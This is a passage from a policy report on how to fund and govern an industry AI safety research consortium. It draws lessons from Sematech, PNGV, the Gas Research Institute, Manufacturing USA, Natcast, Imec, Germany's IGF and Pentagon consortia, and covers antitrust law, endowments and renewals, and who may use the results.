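| Six members, with public money | 30 | 5 | 60 | 8% |
| Six members, dues double | 0 | 10 | 60 | 17% |
| Six members, dues stay the same | 0 | 5 | 30 | 17% |
| Four members, research stays at $60m | 0 | 15 | 60 | 25% |
| Four members, dues stay at $5m | 0 | 5 | 20 | 25% |

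Whether the programme survives depends on what it is worth to each member company. If a member gains $12m a year from the full programme, it will pay $5m or, less willingly, $10m, but not $15m. Once two members have left, the other four would rather close the programme than pay $15m each to keep all of it. They might still keep a smaller one, made up of the projects most useful to themselves.

### A new president and a new kind of car

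In September 1993 President Clinton and the heads of Chrysler, Ford and General Motors announced the Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles. The companies took part through the US Council for Automotive Research, a consortium they had formed the year before. The main goal was a family car that could travel up to 80 miles on a gallon of fuel, about three times as far as a typical 1994 model, without costing more to own. The companies were to build concept cars by 2000 and production prototypes by 2004. Federal agencies spent roughly $250m a year on related research, much of it at government laboratories and suppliers. Some of that research began before the partnership.

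The National Research Council, part of the National Academies, reviewed the partnership seven times between 1994 and 2001 and published each review. All three companies had concept cars ready in 2000. The cars were diesel-electric hybrids that got about 70 to 80 miles per gallon, but they were too expensive. DaimlerChrysler, as Chrysler had become, estimated that its car would cost $7,500 more than an ordinary one. The diesel engines that made the mileage possible also might not meet new federal pollution limits. In its last review, the Council's committee suggested revising the goals and argued that building production prototypes was too close to each company's own business for a joint programme.

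In January 2002 the Bush administration replaced the partnership with FreedomCAR, which focused on longer-term research, especially hydrogen fuel cells. The companies never built the 2004 prototypes, but they kept working with the government laboratories. Some of the research therefore continued under a new name and with a different aim, much as NIST's consortium continued after it dropped "safety" from its title.

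A new government ended the programme, which had already run into technical trouble. The carmakers had little commercial reason to finish the work themselves, because fuel was cheap and many of their customers wanted bigger vehicles. By then, Toyota and Honda, which were not in the partnership, were selling hybrids in the United States.

The reviews were useful because anyone could compare a car with the 80-mile target. AI safety research has no single number like that, so a consortium's reviewers would have to rely on their own judgement of its progress, which a new government could dismiss more easily.

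### The gas surcharge

The American gas industry founded the Gas Research Institute in 1976. From 1978 federal regulators allowed interstate pipelines to collect a surcharge for it, typically a cent or two on each thousand cubic feet of gas. At its peak the surcharge raised close to $200m a year. The institute had to submit its research programme to the regulators for approval. Its work ranged from efficient furnaces to methods of extracting gas from coal seams and shale.

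The surcharge was easy to collect while customers had little choice about where their gas came from. In 1992 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission made pipelines sell transport separately from the gas itself, which let large customers compare suppliers and routes. A pipeline that added the surcharge looked more expensive than one that didn't. If it offered a discount to keep a customer, it might have to absorb the surcharge.

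In 1998 the commission approved a settlement that lowered the surcharge in steps and ended it in 2004. The institute merged with another gas research body in 2000, and the combined organisation, now called GTI Energy, is funded by contracts and voluntary contributions. Some of this money comes from local gas utilities that pool funds for shared projects. Many state regulators let the utilities recover the cost from their customers, who usually can't choose another supplier. This fits Linda Cohen's view that voluntary research bodies do best in regulated or monopolistic industries.

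A levy on AI developers could collapse in a similar way. If one country charged 1 per cent of sales, some customers might switch to a foreign developer or run an open model for free. Charging foreign companies on what they sell in the country, as Romer proposed, would deal with the switch to foreign developers but not the use of open models. The gas levy ended gradually, which at least gave the institute six years to find other income.

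### Institutes that were supposed to pay their own way

Manufacturing USA is a network of research institutes, each run as a partnership between government, companies and universities. One works on robots and another on power electronics. The Commerce, Defense and Energy departments provide baseline funding, which pays for an institute's regular operations. The original plan was for each institute to support itself within five to seven years.

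GAO asked the institutes in 2019 what would happen when the baseline money ended. According to GAO's *Advanced Manufacturing*, some expected to do more short-term projects for private companies and less research for their industry as a whole. Some said they might need more foreign members, and one said it might close. None asked for permanent support, though some wanted another five years. The institutes making these predictions hoped to keep their funding, but Defense Department officials also thought many members might leave if the government did.

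The institutes never really had to operate without federal money. Congress changed the law in 2019 so that the Commerce and Energy Departments could renew their awards, and the Defense Department kept funding its institutes under separate powers. GAO's *Advanced Manufacturing* (2025) found that the agencies had renewed their agreements with 12 institutes by December 2024. The network had grown from 14 institutes to 17 without losing any, but because federal funding continued, this is little evidence of whether they could survive without it.

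A funding delay at the Energy Department gives a better idea of what might happen. PowerAmerica, the power electronics institute, used up its baseline money in April 2021 and didn't get a final new award until late 2024. It survived and kept some projects going from its reserves, but its yearly project spending fell by about four-fifths, from $19m in fiscal 2019 to under $4m in fiscal 2023, and its staff fell from 12 to four. Its members had a commercial use for better electronics, so an AI safety consortium might well lose more.

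Two other Energy Department institutes also went more than a year without an award. One, IACMI, which works on composite materials, still had about $20m from its first award and found other income, though it too cut back its projects. The department blamed the delays on a reorganisation, staff shortages and other work. It had originally planned not to renew the awards, but decided to renew them after Congress changed the law.

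Across the network, other federal money replaced much of the baseline funding. At the Defense Department's institutes, the share of income from other federal sources rose from 32 per cent in fiscal 2019 to 83 per cent in fiscal 2023. One award of over $350m to a biomanufacturing institute accounts for part of the rise, but without it the share would still have been about two-thirds.

Manufacturing USA's *Report to Congress 2025* (2026) makes the network look more independent than this by giving a "co-investment" ratio of 2.4 to 1 for fiscal 2023. The ratio compares $380m from other sources with $160m of baseline federal money. The $380m includes other federal funding as well as state and private money, so companies put in less than $2.40 for each federal dollar. A government that wants to know whether an AI consortium could continue without public money should count all public money together.

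### Natcast

The National Semiconductor Technology Center was meant to help today's chip industry in some of the ways Sematech had helped it earlier. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided for the centre, and the Biden administration chose Natcast, a non-profit set up in 2023, to run it. The centre would offer companies and universities shared facilities for developing new chips, train workers and invest in start-ups.

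On 16 January 2025, four days before President Trump took office, the Commerce Department signed a ten-year agreement with Natcast worth up to $7.4bn. The money made up nearly all of Natcast's funding, according to Verdict's *US Commerce Department revokes $7.4bn Biden-era grant*. In August, Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, declared the agreement void and put NIST in charge of the centre Natcast had been running, as reported in Converge Digest's *Commerce Department Ousts Natcast, Tightens Grip on CHIPS Act Funding*.

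Lutnick's department argued that its own earlier officials had created Natcast unlawfully, because an agency can't set up a corporation to act for the government unless a law specifically allows it. It also accused them of choosing a friendly selection committee and filling Natcast's leadership with former colleagues. These were one administration's accusations against the last, but they show how a long contract signed in an administration's final week can look to its successor.

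CryptoRank's *Trump cancels $7.4 billion chip fund*, which relays an investigation by Politico, reports that over 90 per cent of Natcast's 110 employees lost their jobs within weeks of the cancellation. Projects in several states received orders to stop work. The government had already committed nearly $2bn to facilities.

The centre still formally exists under NIST, but the organisation that was building it is largely gone. Some of the CHIPS Act money also remained. In December 2025 the Commerce Department announced a preliminary agreement to put up to $150m of it into xLight, a start-up developing light sources for chipmaking, in return for a stake.

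Natcast's agreement left out the usual clause letting the government end a contract whenever it likes, according to Particle News' *Commerce Voids $7.4 Billion Natcast Deal, Shifts Chip Center Operations to NIST*. The omission didn't protect Natcast, because the Commerce Department claimed that there had never been a valid contract. An AI consortium that wanted a ten-year commitment would be safer if a law named it, or at least clearly authorised the agency to create it. Even then, a later legislature could withhold the money.

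### Does long public funding prevent capture?

Shortly before Natcast lost its grant, Brady Helwig and Arrian Ebrahimi argued in rebuilding.tech's *Reforming the National Semiconductor Technology Center* that Congress should promise Natcast's centre another five years of money from 2027. They claim that successful chip partnerships relied heavily on public money for their first decade, and that this prevented industry capture. They warn that a centre dependent on membership fees would probably become an outside laboratory for its members.

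The $60m consortium shows why they could be right. With public money, a member that threatens to leave over an awkward study puts 8 per cent of the budget at risk. Without public money, the threat puts 17 per cent at risk, or 25 per cent once two other members have left. The director has more reason to drop the study as that share grows.

Helwig and Ebrahimi's main example is Imec, a Belgian research centre where chipmakers and their suppliers work together. According to *How to Make the NSTC a Moonshot Success* (2024), from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, the Flemish government's share of Imec's funding fell from 90 per cent in 1984 to 50 per cent in 1992, about 20 per cent by 2004 and 17 per cent by 2024. Imec used the early money to build facilities that companies later paid to use.

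But public money has been only a small share of Imec's funding for two decades, and IFP says Imec has stayed independent because so many kinds of company pay fees that none can dictate the research. An AI consortium couldn't easily copy this, because there are only a handful of frontier developers. Admitting other kinds of company, such as chip designers, would also help, though they might have less to gain from paying.

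Public money does not guarantee an independent agenda either. Natcast was almost entirely publicly funded, yet Helwig and Ebrahimi complained that its centre had taken a cautious approach led by industry. At the Innovative Medicines Initiative, companies could turn down work on epidemics even though the EU held half the votes. In both cases the public funder had not kept enough control over which projects were chosen.

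A matching rule can cancel the protection that public money gives the research. Suppose the government gives the $60m consortium one dollar for each dollar of dues. If one of the six members leaves, the consortium loses that member's $5m and another $5m of public money. A member's threat to leave therefore puts 17 per cent of the budget at risk, the same share as if the six members paid for everything. A government that wants its money to protect the research should fix the amount in advance, or give the consortium a year or two to replace a lost member before reducing the match.

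There is some evidence that a consortium's purpose shifts when public funding ends. After Sematech stopped taking federal funds, it admitted foreign companies. Officials in the Manufacturing USA programme told GAO that Sematech then put the industry's success ahead of American competitiveness. Sematech's former leaders thought this shift was sensible because chipmaking had become a global business. The Defense Department wanted to keep funding its institutes partly to preserve its influence over their priorities.

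Public money also affects who can use the results. According to Romer, a voluntary venture has to keep something back for its members, but IFP argues that a consortium with a large share of public funding can give its findings away. An AI safety consortium could therefore continue its research after the subsidy ended but do the public much less good if its members began to keep the results to themselves.

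Public money protects a consortium from companies but makes it dependent on the government. No single company posed much of a threat to Natcast, but it couldn't survive the loss of its one large funder. A government can also use that power to influence which research is done, and a long public grant won't protect a study that both ministers and developers find awkward.

### What a deadline does

Supporters of an end date argue that people spend more carefully when they know the money will run out. A research body with permanent funding may continue weak projects because closing them would upset somebody. Consortium members may also agree to pay more once they believe the government will stop paying.

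The Manufacturing USA institutes provide modest evidence that research can continue after public money ends. By late 2018, all 14 had done some planning for the end of their baseline funding, and 11 had plans to maintain or increase their income from outside the federal government. But only seven had projected their future costs and income, and five had set financial targets. The sponsoring departments hadn't decided how to judge whether an institute could sustain itself, although the Government Accountability Office later reported that they had developed criteria.

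A deadline also gives managers a reason to seek income. Someone who helped design the institutes told GAO that the five-year limit was "somewhat arbitrary" and could distract the institutes from developing technology. Commerce officials said a new technology in their institute's field could take 10 to 12 years or more to come into use. A five-year limit would make that institute look for customers about halfway through that period.

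An end date for public funding can encourage the capture that the funding was supposed to prevent, and the pressure on an AI consortium might be worst before that date. Suppose the $60m consortium loses its public money at the end of year five. In year four, its director has to ask six developers to double their dues, and a critical report on one of their models could arrive in the same month. The consortium is still half publicly funded, but its managers already need the members' goodwill for the next year.

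The threat to end funding works only if people believe it. Congress and the agencies gave up the original limit on funding for the Manufacturing USA institutes, so a new institute may reasonably expect renewal. But agencies sometimes refuse. The Energy Department told GAO in 2024 that it didn't plan to renew REMADE, which works on recycling and reusing materials, after its award ends in 2026. The department's needs had changed, and it no longer thought an institute was the best way to meet them.

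The Department of Energy's *DOE’s REMADE Institute Awards $4.8 Million To Strengthen Materials Recovery and Recycling* describes ten projects meant to bring methods that already work in the laboratory into commercial use. Research like this can lose most of its value if further funding is refused before a company is ready to take over. The same applies to a safety method that researchers have tried on small models but not yet on a frontier one.

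A government can keep research institutes disciplined without setting a single end date for their funding. Germany's Fraunhofer institutes, which do applied research for companies and public bodies, get about a third of their budgets from the government with no time limit and earn the rest from contracts. Institutes that bring in more outside money receive more base funding, and one that runs a deficit for several years can close.

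That formula suits an institute whose job is to solve companies' technical problems, but it would be bad for AI safety because the consortium could earn more public money by doing the work developers most wanted to buy. Helwig and Ebrahimi instead propose promising the body a long life but reviewing its projects regularly and dropping the ones that aren't working. Reviewers can do that without asking whether the results please the members.

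### Endowments, commitments and renewals

A government can try to make the money last in three main ways.

| | How the money arrives | What could still stop it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endowment | In one payment, which the consortium invests | Poor investments, or a legal challenge to the gift | The government can't easily stop a body that is failing |
| Multi-year commitment | Over a fixed period, under a contract or law | A new government, or a legislature that withholds funds | All the money may stop at once |
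| Staged renewal | In blocks, each after a review | A bad review, or a late one | Managers may avoid work that could put renewal at risk |

An endowment gives the most independence, from ministers as well as members, but it is expensive. A fund that paid out 4 per cent a year would need $750m to replace the government's $30m a year permanently. A cheaper fund of about $243m, earning 4 per cent a year, could pay out $30m at the end of each year for ten years before running out.

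To get most of the protection an endowment offers, the government would have to transfer the money to a separate trust. A promise to pay later, which is what Natcast had, would protect the research less. The trust's purpose might also stop making sense after years of change in AI. Endowing the members' own consortium would be particularly risky, because the government would have little left to withhold if developers took control of the agenda. Endowing an independent body that studies the developers' models would make more sense.

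A multi-year commitment costs less at the start and lets researchers plan. IFP recommends one that changes over time, modelled on Imec. For the first five years, public money would pay for most of the facilities. For the next five, companies would pay more towards joint projects while the government still funded large investments. After that, the centre could sell services to individual companies. That last step would suit AI safety poorly, because a consortium that sold tests to developers would depend for income on the companies whose models it was testing.

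The Manufacturing USA institutes now have staged renewal, which each department handles differently. At NIST, outside experts question the institute for two days, and NIST's director decides whether to renew it. The Defense Department reviews its institutes every five years and, if it decides not to renew one, phases out the baseline money within two years. The Energy Department asks for a full application and judges it on its merits. The department's long delays show that a government can do serious damage by starting even a careful review too late.

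For an AI consortium, staged renewal with a long notice period looks like the best of the three. The government could guarantee five years of funding, have outsiders review the work in the third year, and announce its decision by the end of the fourth. The reviewers' criteria should include whether the consortium had studied questions its members disliked, so that pursuing members' dues wouldn't be the safest way to win renewal. If the government decided not to renew, the public share could fall over three years from $30m to $20m, then $10m, then nothing. If all six members kept paying, each one's dues would rise from $5m to about $6.7m, then $8.3m, then $10m.

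The members should have to give notice too. If a developer had to pay dues for two more years after announcing its departure, it couldn't immediately punish the consortium for an unwelcome result. Developers might be reluctant to agree, but the requirement would be a fair test of their commitment before the government committed itself. So far they have shown little sign of wanting to pay for long. Nobody seems to have made a large addition to the AI Safety Fund since 2023.

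## Who may join, who owns the results and who checks the spending?

A developer that leaves a consortium at least had the chance to belong to it. Smaller developers may never get that chance.

### The price of a seat

Sematech's dues had a minimum of $1m and a maximum of $15m, so a company with sales of $20m would have paid 5 per cent of its sales, and one with sales of $5bn only 0.3 per cent. An AI consortium could drop the minimum, but a small organisation would still have to spare staff for the work.

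A narrow definition of "frontier developer" can shut out companies that could afford the fee. Requiring members to have used a certain amount of computing to train a model excludes a company that builds a strong model with less computing by adapting someone else's. Requiring a minimum level of sales excludes a company that gives its model away. The Frontier Model Forum had six members in 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. 李 reports fears that the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI will become a barrier to entry and that open-model developers will struggle to get a say in its standards.

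A consortium may need to keep some meetings small, because developers won't discuss an unreleased model freely in a group as large as NIST's consortium. But it can restrict those meetings and still let any developer propose projects, apply for grants and read the results. A government that pays half the costs could reasonably insist on this open access.

### What antitrust law allows

A closed group of leading companies also raises questions under antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output as illegal without examining their effects. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Rivals and customers, as well as the government, can sue, and private plaintiffs who win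 normally collect three times their losses.

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984 to reassure companies that wanted to do research together. It requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, and sometimes lets a venture that wins its case recover its legal fees. It can also limit damages to the actual loss. If a rival proved that a venture had cost it $20m, the venture would then owe that amount plus interest and legal costs, instead of $60m.

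According to the Department of Justice, the rule of reason and the provision on legal fees apply automatically, but the limit on damages applies only after the venture notifies the antitrust agencies. Under Congress's original text, the limit covers only conduct within the scope of the notification. A consortium that notified the agencies about joint testing and later began building models together would need to update its notice for the limit to cover that work.

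Congress extended the Act to joint production in 1993 and to organisations that develop standards in 2004. In its 1993 findings, recorded in the U.S. Code, Congress acknowledged that companies may have been wrong to think that antitrust law prevented useful cooperation. The Act was partly meant to correct that misunderstanding, and it doesn't give anyone immunity. It doesn't protect members that divide up markets, restrict one another's sales or exchange price or cost information that the research doesn't require.

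Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies this law to AI. He thinks courts would probably uphold most joint safety work, such as testing one another's models or sharing incident reports. But he worries that developers will avoid it anyway, because even a lawsuit they win takes time and money. Anthropic has asked regulators to say what kinds of cooperation they allow. Still, in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, though only on models that were already public.

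The legal risk is greater when members act together on what they find. If a joint study showed that a new training method makes models deceptive, the Act would probably cover the study. But if the members then agreed not to release models trained that way, a court could treat this as an agreement to limit output. Each developer could lawfully stop on its own, and all of them could stop if a law required it. Felstead thinks that developers who let an independent auditor tell them when to pause would have a better defence than rivals who signed a contract with one another, but they would still be at some risk.

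### Felstead's remedies

Felstead would amend the Act to allow pauses that respond to a specific safety problem, last for a limited time and are open to review. Leading developers could abuse this by agreeing on a pause just as a newcomer was about to overtake them, so someone outside the group would have to confirm the danger.

He also supports an exemption modeled on a 2015 cybersecurity law, which let companies exchange information about threats without violating antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for information about "frontier model risk". Almost any of a rival's plans, including its release dates, could be relevant to risk, so the exemption could protect more than safety work. Its draft would let the antitrust agencies ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct even when the exemption covered it.

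The agencies could also act without Congress. In December 2024 they withdrew guidelines from 2000 that had created "safety zones" for collaborations unlikely to do harm. A research venture could qualify if at least three independent efforts outside it were close substitutes for its own research. If four of seven developers doing similar safety research formed a consortium, the other three would be enough to put it in the safety zone, but if all seven joined, none would be left outside. Admitting everyone is fairer to small developers, but it removes the independent research that the old test required. Felstead wants new guidelines with a safe harbour for AI safety research, though private plaintiffs could still sue.

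The simplest of Felstead's remedies is a business review letter. Companies describe their plan to the Justice Department, which replies that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. The answer doesn't bind the department later. Felstead suggests that developers may not have asked for a review because a refusal to answer would leave them more worried. A government that wanted to subsidise a consortium could make the review a condition of funding, which would give developers a reason to ask.

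### Who can use the results

A developer outside the consortium has less to complain about if it can use what the consortium discovers, such as a way to detect when attackers have hijacked an AI agent.

| | Member | Government agency | Developer outside | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Members-only rights** | Uses it freely | Needs a licence | Needs a licence | Sees it only if it leaks |
| **Government-use rights added** | Uses it freely | Uses it for its own purposes | Needs a licence | Sees it only if it leaks |
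| **Open publication** | Uses it freely | Uses it freely | Uses it freely | Can study it too |

Kraprayoon's consortium would work like the middle row. That would protect a defence agency's AI agents but not necessarily those of a hospital that buys from a small developer. Open publication is the better rule for most defensive research, because a hijacked agent can do damage no matter who built it. But open publication also gives companies less reason to pay for membership. A consortium could offset this by giving members the results six months early, though non-members' customers would be less protected in the meantime.

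A consortium has to keep a few results, such as a way round a safeguard against biological weapons, from attackers. But if only members receive them, other developers won't know that their models have the same weakness. The consortium should warn every affected developer privately and publish once they have fixed the problem, as software security researchers often do. This is harder with open models, because a developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, so some results about them may have to stay secret for years.

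Someone also has to decide who can be trusted with restricted results, which has been a problem for military consortia. The DOD Inspector General (2021) recommended controls to vet members properly and to send sensitive requests only to those with the right security clearance. It also recommended that officials review all the information members receive as a whole, since documents that are harmless separately can reveal something sensitive in combination. Ordinary test reports from an AI consortium, read together, might likewise show an attacker which safeguards tend to fail.

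### Germany's Industrial Collective Research programme

Germany's Industrial Collective Research programme, known by its German initials as IGF, dates from 1954 and shares research results with a whole industry. It pays for research at an early enough stage that competitors can share it. Companies take part through non-profit research associations, usually one for each industry or technology, such as welding. AiF (2024), the associations' umbrella body, counted 85 associations, with links to about 135,000 companies and 1,200 research institutions.

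*Erweiterte Erfolgskontrolle des Programms zur Förderung der Industriellen Gemeinschaftsforschung (IGF)* (Kind, Ehrenberg-Silies and colleagues, 2013), commissioned by the economics ministry, evaluates the programme. Its budget was €141.5m in 2012. A company or a research institute suggests a problem, and the association's committees help to turn it into a proposal. Volunteer reviewers from science and business judge how new the work is and how useful it would be to the industry. Once the ministry approves the funding, universities and research institutes do the work. A committee of companies, averaging between eight and nine members, follows each project and often lends it materials, machine time or advice.

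Companies don't have to invest directly, so small ones can easily take part. In a survey of about 1,600 companies, 10 per cent did no research of their own and another 28 per cent did it only occasionally. Small and medium-sized companies were closely involved in developing the idea for about three-quarters of projects, and large companies for 46 per cent. This suggests that the biggest members don't always set the agenda, but the same may not hold in frontier AI, which has far fewer small companies than German industry.

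About two-thirds of the companies surveyed had used at least one result in their own business since 2007. Research institutes reported that 59 per cent of projects had helped to improve an existing process and 42 per cent an existing product. New processes and products were less common, at 23 and 15 per cent. The institutes rated the technical benefit to smaller companies as high in 75 per cent of projects, but the economic benefit in only about 55 per cent. They were judging their own work, so those figures may be too high.

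Although the results were open, companies on a project's committee usually knew about them first, while others mostly had to wait for a publication or an event. About 60 per cent of the companies surveyed thought the programme should spread its results more widely, but 97 per cent said they would join a committee again. Early knowledge and contacts may therefore be enough to attract members without exclusive rights, at least when joining costs so little.

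Some results also reached companies through technical standards. Between one and four years after they ended, 6 per cent of the projects had contributed to work on a standard, and researchers thought another 32 per cent had the potential to. An AI consortium could spread a good safety test in the same way, because a developer that never read the research might still have to meet the standard.

The programme would be too slow for much AI research. Getting from recognising a problem to applying for money took nine months on average, and approval took almost 11 more in 2010. An AI version would need a faster route for urgent projects, perhaps with reviewers who had agreed in advance to reply within a fortnight.

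For decades AiF, an umbrella body for associations, administered the programme under which its own members applied for grants. The ministry then put the work out to tender, and DLR Projektträger, which manages research programmes for German ministries, won the contract in 2023, according to its *Geschäftsbericht 2023* (2024). AiF has not run the programme since the start of 2024, though its member associations still propose the research. The AI Safety Fund made the opposite change when the Frontier Model Forum took over its administration.

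The change also separated administration from lobbying. AIF (2025), as the body is now called, wants €1bn for industrial research funding. It says the 2026 federal budget provides too little, at €772.5m for four programmes including IGF. A body that campaigns for a bigger budget shouldn't also certify that the money is well spent.

Nobody seems to have shown yet whether the new administrator does the job better. AiF's *Industrielle Gemeinschaftsforschung* (2022) reported that a later evaluation by the consultancy Kienbaum had found the programme effective, but the report predates the change and AiF was describing its own work. A paper by DLR Projektträger (2026) on support for smaller companies uses the programme as an example, but DLR Projektträger now has a similar interest in the programme looking good.

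### How the Pentagon pays through management firms

The US Defense Department has paid far more through consortia than Germany has. It uses other transaction agreements, typically in this way:

1. The department signs one agreement covering a whole consortium. A management firm acts as the single point of contact.
2. Companies and universities join the consortium.
3. A military office describes what it needs, and the firm sends the description to the members.
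4. Members propose projects, and government officials choose the winners.
5. The department commits money for each project. The firm passes it on to the winning member and receives a fee for its work.

The recipients form a consortium, but unlike Sematech's members, they don't jointly decide what to research. The consortium is mostly a list of organisations that may bid. That gives developers less chance to steer the programme, but also less reason to pool their knowledge. A government that wanted rivals to share safety research would have to require it in the project terms.

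GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2022) found that the Department of Defense committed over $24bn to consortia for prototypes in fiscal years 2019 to 2021, some of it for work on Covid-19. Edwards's *GAO Analyzes Pentagon's Use of Consortia-Based Other Transaction Agreements* (2022) reports that the medical defence consortium received $8bn, the armaments consortium $5bn and the aviation and missiles consortium $2.6bn. These three received almost two-thirds of the total.

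Requests go to members, so who can compete for a project depends on who has joined. George Mason University identified 42 consortia in May 2022, of which 38 worked with the Defense Department. A researcher on that study told Federal News Network that about 77 per cent of members were "non-traditional" contractors, meaning companies outside the usual group of defence suppliers. This suggests that ordinary companies can join. But only 12 of the 42 consortia provided membership data, and a count of members doesn't show who won the money. An AI consortium could publish its requests and let a successful applicant join afterwards.

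The management firms' fees are another weak point. Washington Technology's *Spending through OTAs lack of guidance, data, IG finds* (2021) summarised the Inspector General's finding that officials lacked guidance on negotiating these fees, which were often a percentage of the award. Each percentage point on $24bn would come to $240m. A firm paid by percentage earns more when a project's price goes up, even if it does no extra work. GAO compared the rates and payment methods in a selection of agreements and found that the department had given its contracting staff limited information to help them plan. An AI agency could avoid most of these problems by paying a fixed fee and putting the contract out to competition every few years.

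The department also lacked a reliable record of where the money went, because the federal contracts database wasn't set up to track consortium awards or the projects under them. GAO recommended that the department systematically track how much each consortium received. The department agreed, and in July 2022 it told its contracting offices to report both the consortium and the members doing the work. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* still lists the recommendation as partly addressed.

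GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) again concluded that better contracting data would help the department judge whether the agreements were effective. Without such data in an AI programme, it would be hard to tell whether a $50m subsidy had paid for university research or for work inside the largest developers. The funding agreement could require the consortium to publish the manager's fee and every project's recipient, amount and purpose, except for details that would help an attacker.
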